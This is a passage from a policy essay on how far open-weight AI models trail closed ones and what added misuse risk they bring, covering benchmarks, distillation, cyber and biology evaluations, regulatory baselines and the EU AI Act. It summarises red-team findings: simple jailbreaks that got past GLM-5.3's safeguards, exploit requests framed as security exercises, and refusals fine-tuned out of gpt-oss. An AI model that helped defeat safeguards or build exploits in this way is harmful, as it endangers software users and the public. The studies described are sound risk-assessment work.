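Epoch also measured the gap in points and got an average of 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI's later analysis of the trend, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points should take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model that is probably a little worse therefore still counts as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

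For Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the end of May, the measured lag depends heavily on the margin of error. Its score then was 151.6, a level that closed models first passed on November 18, 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro. On a strict count, K2.6 was 191 days behind on May 28. If the margin of error lets it tie with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more, the count starts from the next closed model to take the lead, GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026, and the lag falls to 112 days.

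The frontier also moves in jumps rather than along the straight line of the 14-point trend, so a tenth of a point can change the measured lag by seven weeks. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in Epoch's September data. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55 and was released 133 days before Moonshot announced K3. If K3 had scored 158.5, the lag would still have been 133 days, but at 158.6 it would have been 84 days, measured from GPT-5.5. The 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which includes both of those scores.

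Finally, the 8 points and the 14 points a year come from different versions of the index. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in. Between May and September, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Kimi K2.6's fell from 151.6 to 151.0. The gap between them widened from 7.8 points to 10.7, although neither model had changed.

Today's best open model is plausibly at least as good as the closed models of about four months ago. Someone waiting for an open model that is probably as good as a given closed one, such as a hospital that wants to replace a service it rents, should plan on six or seven months.

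### Private tests and unreleased models

Epoch warns that its figure may understate the real gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks with usable results for both open and closed models, open models in 2026 were about 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. These estimates measure the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and an open model reaching it.

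A plausible reason is that developers of open models tune them harder for well-known public tests. If so, the private figure is a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work. But it may be somewhat too high, for two reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a model scores lower if the host sets it up badly. Closed developers may also have seen some of the supposedly private questions.

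Epoch's other warning concerns closed models that the public cannot use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, assumes that Mythos finished training in mid-February. If so, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable to the public in June. An estimate of how far Moonshot is behind Anthropic's internal models, rather than its public ones, should add a delay of this kind to the lag.

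They should also subtract the open developer's own delay. Moonshot, for example, offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days after training it. Long delays at closed laboratories are therefore not new, and they don't by themselves explain why measured lags are shorter than in 2023.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of language model development. They divide this history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and test the models of each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the agentic era.

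That trend rests on three points, and the last depends on which model is treated as the leader. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it, down about 30% from 8.5 months. The method also measures the time to match the first model of an era, while the leading companies keep releasing better ones. The two leading companies released a model every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic era.

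Another forecast shows how risky it is to extend such lines. In June 2026, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) plotted the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and half-jokingly projected that it would reach zero on December 3. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin also plotted the lag on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average had stayed flat at just under five months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar comparison. Using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, it puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Mozilla describes this calculation as simplified.

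Open models have appeared to lag further behind on less familiar tasks. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that no open model had matched o1 on *WeirdML*, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, 11 months after o1-preview came out. On the ECI, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 had passed o1-preview within about four months. More recently, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Overall, the lag on public tests has probably fluctuated around four or five months since 2024, with no clear trend.

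### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and hacking

A single average can't describe a model that matches the frontier at one task and is far behind at another. Across 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Mozilla collected further comparisons, most of them run by the developers themselves. K3 was well behind Fable 5 on expert-graded professional work, and Moonshot concedes that K3 is less polished in conversation. Cloutier and colleagues report that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, but they prefer Fable for daily work.

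In July 2026, Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its US rivals. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw and has to build a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the overall scores.

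| Test | Kimi K3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks in a computer's command line) | 88.3 | 88.8 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FrontierSWE (real software problems) | 81.2 | 86.6 (Fable 5) |
| Joint hacking assessment | 32.2% | 76.2% (average of top US models) |

Only a few weeks later, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was much stronger. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.AI tested. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, puts the model in the same class as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old, because both can build a complete attack without human help.

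GLM-5.3 looks further from the closed frontier on a broader measure, Epoch's index of hacking ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was the best open model on the index, but that lag is still longer than Epoch's four-month lag for general capability.

AISI had published its own estimate in July, before it could test GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack alone. One such attack takes 32 steps,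 which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. Open models were cheaper, too. On tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15.

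CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. This is consistent with a lag of a few months, because the best closed models had just improved sharply. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April, made some of the largest gains AISI had ever seen, so a model that matched the best of February was already far behind in June.

In July, it was not yet known whether open models would repeat that jump as quickly. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that one had. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights were published. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Because the frontier moved unusually fast during this period, the result is better evidence of how closely open models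 follow than an average over slower months.

### From published weights to actual use

A capability can be widely available long before many people use it. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model many times and never run it, while a hosting company may download it once and serve it to millions of people.

Traffic figures are better but cover only part of the market. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led in weekly requests for 51 weeks. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's programming interface at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because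 OpenAI had five more months to grow by August. Open models' small share of revenue suggests that customers still use closed models for their most valuable work.

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData also surveyed developers. Of those who used AI models, 79% used open ones and 71% closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to move from experiment to finished product. 27% of developers named the cost of computing as a difficulty, and 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance. Only 17% said open models did not perform well enough. For most of these developers, cheaper hardware and easier installation would increase use more than a shorter lag behind closed models would.

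Open weights make the clearest difference in the spread of capabilities to ordinary hardware, since nobody can run a closed model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below.

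### How followers catch up

Most leading open developers have far fewer chips than the closed leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI combined. It argues that a shortcut to make up for this difference helps followers catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

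The ability to invent new methods probably doesn't spread easily. DeepSeek's methods show that a company short of chips can have excellent ideas. But testing ideas also takes chips, and the largest advances, including the design behind modern language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so the leaders can outbid most rivals for talent. Skill still matters among followers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for that model is that Z.AI "is very good at what they do" and has worked on the series for longer than almost anyone in the industry. The first GLM dates from March 2021.

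Followers can also rediscover what a leader has done without seeing its work. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason at length, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower years of doubt, but the follower still has to work out the details and train a model while the leader keeps improving its own models.

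Epoch AI thinks the most convincing explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers, and it helps the leader little because the leader has no stronger model to copy. DeepSeek used distillation to train open Qwen models on answers from R1. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on a school mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%, so a small model can't learn everything R1 can do.

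Closed laboratories say that rivals are distilling their models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Google complained that one actor had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, as Fast Company Middle East reported. If each answer ran to 10,000 tokens, 100,000 prompts would yield 1 billion tokens, only a quarter of the roughly 4 billion that Epoch AI estimates it takes to distill R1. MiniMax may have collected far more from Claude, perhaps 100 billion tokens, which would be enough to improve a model noticeably.

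These companies have a commercial interest in blaming imitation, and it remains uncertain how much any particular model owes to it. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. Distillation can't replace all of a model's training, because learning to reason across many kinds of task also takes long practice by trial and error.

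Whatever the mix of causes, followers need much less computation. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released nearly six months after GPT-5, took about a tenth of the computation and scored within two points of it, though the computation figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If followers continue to have roughly a tenth as many chips as the leaders, their lag may stay the same. It will probably grow if American export rules and the leaders' new data centres widen the difference in computing power, or if the leaders gain more from using their own models for research.

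### What would happen without open release

Nearly all of these causes would still operate if nobody published weights. Followers could still distil closed models, engineers would still change jobs, and everyone would still know what the leader had achieved. Several followers have kept their models closed and reached about the same level of capability as those that published weights. On Epoch's index, Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 152.6 in April 2026, and Z.AI's open GLM-5.1 scored 150.9 the same week. In September 2025, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek's open V3.2-Exp came out five days apart and scored 143.8 and 145.0.

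A company's position seems to depend more on its chips and staff than on whether it publishes. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so much of the lag attributed to openness may instead come from Chinese companies' shortage of chips. The leading American open model is further behind than the best Chinese ones. Amazon could download Kimi K3 from late July, yet its Ergo was about three months behind K3.1 Pro in December.

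The closed followers could also study what others had published, so they don't clearly show how fast capabilities would spread without open releases. Without any open releases, Moonshot and Alibaba would have lacked the methods they took from DeepSeek, though they learned those mainly from its papers. The strongest case that the weights themselves matter comes from smaller firms such as Cursor and Harvey, which would probably have had to pay to use a closed model on its developer's terms.

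The history of the frontier is also evidence against crediting openness with most of the pace of progress. Before September 2024, the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The rate rose to 14 points a year with the first reasoning models, which OpenAI developed and kept closed. Open models have stayed a few months behind throughout, so they must have sped up by about as much. DeepSeek's R1 later helped many other developers follow OpenAI, and Epoch AI notes that it persuaded the Chinese company Baidu to start publishing weights.

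Moonshot sold access to K3 before it published the weights, so a programmer who wanted a cheap, capable model could have had one even if the weights had stayed private. Only users who had to run the model on their own machines, such as some hospitals, needed the weights to be published.

Even those users would not have waited long for a similar model if Moonshot alone had withheld K3. Four weeks after Moonshot announced K3, DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro that scored about two points lower on Epoch's index, equivalent to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace. With so many developers releasing similar models, users lose little when any one release is withheld. A rule that held back every open developer at once would also remove the substitutes, so users could lose far more than they would from losing K3 alone.

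## Evidence on the risk that open models add

Criminals gain little from the release of a model when they already have something as good. The model's marginal risk therefore depends on whether the analyst compares it with other open models, closed models with working safeguards, or closed models with their safeguards switched off. This choice can determine whether the model looks harmless or alarming.

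### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to analyse one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond closed models and older tools.
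5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against this list and found six incomplete. Those six could still have been right about the danger, but they couldn't show on their own that open models had increased it. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

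Going through the steps can separate threats that people usually lump together. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same ones, and no one was known to have successfully used an open model this way to cause harm. They judged that open models added more risk in the case of fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but a fine-tuned open image model let someone with no skill make them of a particular person, often on a phone or laptop. Several incidents had already harmed victims.

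The method has limits that matter for lawmakers. It doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A cyber case: attacking Firefox before users update

The 2024 judgement about software flaws was based on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. A newer case, involving the Firefox browser, tests that assumption. A gang with little expertise might want to steal files and passwords from Firefox users. When Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repairs a security flaw, the repair appears in the browser's public code before it reaches users' computers. Anyone who can work out the flaw from the repair can attack users during this interval, which security specialists call the patch gap.

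The gap is an old weakness, but few attackers could exploit it. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit. The main defence was to update quickly, which closed the gap in a browser before most attackers were ready.

That defence now looks much weaker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment for Epoch AI. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, the fastest in 12 hours. Each attack could read a file on a user's computer as soon as the user visited a web page. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

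That price excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. An organised gang could still afford that. The researchers spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome and failed to break into it. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on October 27 after the researchers reported it, so later attacks should be harder.

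GLM-5.3 added very little to this danger compared with the best closed models. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview could build 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox repairs without human help. But a gang had no access to that restricted model, so the relevant comparison is with a closed model that has its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic and were comparing a rival's product with their own. A determined criminal would also try more than simple techniques. Ament and colleagues offer some independent support, though. They presented the work as a security exercise, as a real attacker could, and no provider of GLM-5.3 refused.

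That detail also complicates the case against open weights. The researchers paid to use the model through providers' interfaces. If Z.AI had kept the weights private and sold access with equally weak safeguards, an attacker would have had much the same help. The published weights matter more once providers tighten their rules, because an attacker who can rent enough hardware can then run their own copy.

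To defend against the new risk, Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and shorten the wait before users receive them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who needs 12 hours can still attack before the update arrives. The researchers make no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

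### What government tests measure

In 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that the American models did better in nearly every category. In the NIST announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called this proof that "American AI dominates". The detailed results deserve more trust than officials' summaries, because officials have a reason to stress the weakness of Chinese models if they want to promote American products, or the danger of those models if they want to restrict them.

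For a while, evaluations suggested that open models added little danger from hacking. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a late-2025 model, was weaker at multi-step hacking tasks than even older American models such as GPT-5. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, and a simulated break-in at a company. NIST reports that K3 never took full control of the target in ExploitBench, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 flaws on average. In the simulated break-in, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.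 A well-defended network should be harder to break into, because the simulated company had no staff watching for intruders, triggering an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

CAISI called the later GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that its ability to exploit them grew far more than the company intended. Developers therefore have to test the finished model, because their training plans don't reliably predict what it will be able to do.

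CAISI's comparisons can understate the danger of open models to society if people read them as measures of marginal risk. CAISI switches off the filters around American closed models to find out the most those models can do. Criminals usually have to use them with the filters on, so open models are at less of a disadvantage in criminal use than in CAISI's tests. CAISI also leaves the open models' trained refusals in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them.

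GLM-5.2's refusals were inconsistent anyway. It refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to do work that involved building exploits without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct, so the result is evidence about Z.AI's safeguards but much weaker evidence about whether the model could help anyone make a weapon.

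### A biology case: OpenAI attacks its own model

Much of the information that would help someone with little training produce a known, dangerous pathogen was public before language models existed. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to such information beyond what the internet provided. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. Laboratory work takes practical skill, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous material.

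*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public attempt to measure the risk that an open model adds. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which was about to release the open-weight model gpt-oss. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues instead took the role of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

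They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version, with web access, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges. They compared the resulting models with OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open ones: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most tests some other open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. The modified model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored lower than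 o3 on every hacking test and failed in all the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses these results to assess whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of danger, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal safety group concluded that even the modified model fell short of High, and OpenAI published the weights.

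Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models for biology, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 errs in the other direction. For biology, they used a version of o3 that hardly ever refuses, as an upper limit on what someone could get by tricking the public service. A real user would probably get less from o3, and so gain more from gpt-oss than the scores suggest. All the tests were proxies, since nobody tried to make anything.

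The result is now more useful as an example of how to test than as reassurance about open models in general. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. CAISI rated the open model GLM-5.2 about equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If biological skill has risen along with general skill, open models have passed the level at which OpenAI began taking extra precautions. A study as careful as the one on gpt-oss could overturn this inference. Until someone does one, the findings from 2024 and 2025 can't support the claim that the best open models of late 2026 add little biological risk.

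### Misuse outside the laboratory

The clearest real harm from open models is still the fake sexual imagery that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024. Most of the public evidence on hacking concerns interest and opportunity. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a consultant who saw people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. These discussions show that criminals want the model, but people on these forums also boast, so they may overstate how easily it helps them.

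In August, Axios reported an attack on Taiwan's government that involved open-source AI agents. An agent is software that directs a model through a series of steps, and open-source agents can also run on closed models. The case is therefore evidence that attackers use AI, but not that they needed published weights.

The short list of cases is weak evidence that open models are safe. A closed developer can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody keeps such records when a criminal runs a downloaded model privately. Closed models therefore probably account for a larger share of documented misuse than of actual misuse. Image abuse is an exception because the victims and the public can see the pictures.

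### Ten releases that each pass

Suppose a regulator scores the danger of each model in points and permits a release if the model scores no more than 5 points above the most dangerous one already available. Ten developers then release models in turn, each scoring 3 points above the last. All ten releases are permitted, but the most dangerous available model now scores 30 points higher than before, six times the increase the regulator would have accepted in a single release. A single developer could do the same by releasing a model in ten stages that each add 3 points.

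Wallace and colleagues warn that real releases could add up in this way, since each one raises the baseline for the next.

The obvious fix is to compare every model with the level of danger on the day the law took effect. The first release, at 3 points, still passes. The second, at 6, fails, as do all later ones, so the danger stays at 3. But a foreign developer beyond the law's reach could then publish a model at 30 points.

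| Model proposed for release | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic model at 30 points | Passes and adds nothing | Fails, although the danger is already public |
| Domestic model at 33 points | Passes and adds 3 points | Fails, which prevents the extra 3 points |

A fixed baseline denies domestic users a 30-point model even though criminals can still download the foreign one. A moving baseline avoids this problem, but it lets the most reckless developer set the baseline for everyone else.

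A fixed baseline also goes out of date as defences improve. Suppose faster software updates cut the harm from every hacking model by 10 points. A model that once scored 12 now scores 2 and should pass, but it will fail if the regulator keeps using the old score. The regulator can also underestimate harm. Tse and colleagues point out that a release-day comparison doesn't show how much harm a model will do later, because other people can fine-tune it. They propose setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new evaluation. The regulator can't recall a published model after retesting it, but can warn defenders and correct the baseline for the next decision.

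OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss suggest a better rule. A regulator could allow any model below a fixed ceiling, and allow one above it only if it adds almost nothing to what criminals can already get. With a ceiling of 5 points, the second domestic release, at 6, would fail. After the foreign release, a domestic model at 30 would pass and one at 33 would fail. A series of small, legal releases could no longer gradually raise the danger, though a foreign developer still could. The regulator would also need to consider more than the score, because a domestic copy that is cheaper or easier to run could make an existing danger available to more people.

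For this rule, "what criminals can already get" has to mean closed models with their filters and account checks in place. If the regulator instead counted what closed models can do without these safeguards, open models would nearly always pass, because they are usually less capable than the best closed models.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version without documents that seemed relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main dataset. Another filter used a small AI classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the strictest one removed. Filtering took less than 1% of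 the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtering still limited what the models relearned, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion on which the models were originally trained. The experiment therefore rules out a small attack but provides little evidence about a much larger one. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and a stronger model might infer more of the information its developer left out.

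Filtering harmful information out of a model's training data can't stop the model from using that information when someone supplies it in a prompt. Circuit breaking, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text internally, offered some protection against this. But none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

Removing only part of the biology data from training may not reduce a model's ability in biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such cut, and found no noticeable difference in biology. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut. It still suggests that a regulator should base any credit for filtering on how well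 the filter worked.

Filtering training data looks much less promising against hacking. GLM-5.3 became better at building attacks because Z.AI rewarded it during practice, and deleting documents from its training data would not have prevented that. Moonshot reportedly reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. It might have been even stronger without the reduction.

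Modular training, a more flexible approach, would collect dangerous knowledge in one separable part of the network, which the developer would delete before publishing the weights. Approved laboratories could use the complete model through a closed service, and the developer would not have to pay for two full training runs. However, any dangerous knowledge that spreads to the rest of the network would be released with the public version. Deleting the separable part also does not stop users from pasting the missing information into a prompt. A developer that wants credit for modular training should have to show that its published model survives the attacks O'Brien and colleagues used on filtered models.

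### Attackers and defenders in cyber security

Defenders have a natural advantage in software because one repair can protect millions of people. AI already helps them find flaws to repair. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe flaws it repaired in all of 2025. Anthropic's partners later used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

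Both of these impressive results came from closed models, so they are better evidence that AI helps defenders than that defenders need the weights. The best example of that need is Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2 while investigating a break-in because American models refused to help, according to Axios. Closed providers' filters can mistake a victim for an attacker, and a defender with an open model doesn't have to convince a provider that it is the victim.

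GLM-5.2 may have suited defenders better than attackers. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that it was in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws, while CAISI scored it at less than half of Mythos Preview's level at exploiting them. A defender mainly needs to find a flaw to repair it, while an attacker also has to turn it into a working attack. GLM-5.3 reduced that advantage two months later.

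The defenders' larger problem is time, because finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the patch, and the Firefox experiment shows that the patch itself can help attackers. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI to find and patch flaws in their suppliers' software without waiting for the suppliers. Open models would be well suited to this, because the provider of a closed model may block requests to look for weaknesses in another company's product. But a patch that the supplier hasn't tested could break something else, and small organisations may not have anyone who can check it.

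Who gets a new capability first may therefore matter more than whether it eventually becomes open. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by some months, and UK AISI treats that gap as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If they use those months well, attackers will find fewer flaws to exploit, and a later open release can help the defenders whom closed providers turn away. Openly releasing a frontier model would give both sides the same model on the same day, and attackers can usually act faster than a hospital can update its computers. The industry letter's claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers' is sound, but it supports giving defenders early access more than it supports publishing models immediately.

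### Attackers and defenders in biology

A new vaccine or treatment to counter a biological attack takes far longer to test, manufacture and deliver than a software update, and an attacker might need to succeed only once. Defence also depends on a fairly small number of laboratories, manufacturers and health agencies, and a closed developer could verify their identities and give them fuller access to its model. Publishing the weights therefore adds less to biological defence than to cyber security, where every organisation with a computer has something to protect.

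The best argument on the other side is that open models may not help attackers much either. If practical skill is the main obstacle, a model that only explains things won't help a novice much. Many ordinary biologists would also benefit from a model they could adapt and run privately. But the evidence that models give attackers little help comes from much weaker models, and better help with troubleshooting could make up for some of the missing skill.

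Precautions also have fewer drawbacks in biology than in hacking. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering the training data took little computation, did no measurable harm to unrelated abilities and blocked inexpensive attempts to restore the knowledge. Researchers who need the missing knowledge could get it from a closed model or give the open model the relevant documents, although attackers could supply documents too. Developers have no comparable filter for hacking. A duty to filter before release is therefore easier to defend for biology, while for hacking there is a stronger case for testing models and delaying their release to give defenders time to make repairs.

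## The European Union's open-source exemption and its incentives

The EU's AI Act exempts the developers of some open models from preparing two sets of documents and from appointing a representative in the EU, but not from safety testing. The Act generally requires safety tests only for general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, whether open or closed. The exemption therefore saves paperwork, and its effect on AI development depends on whether that saving persuades developers to release more models openly.

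### What the Act excuses

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately, with an open-source exemption for each. A model is the trained network, while a system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

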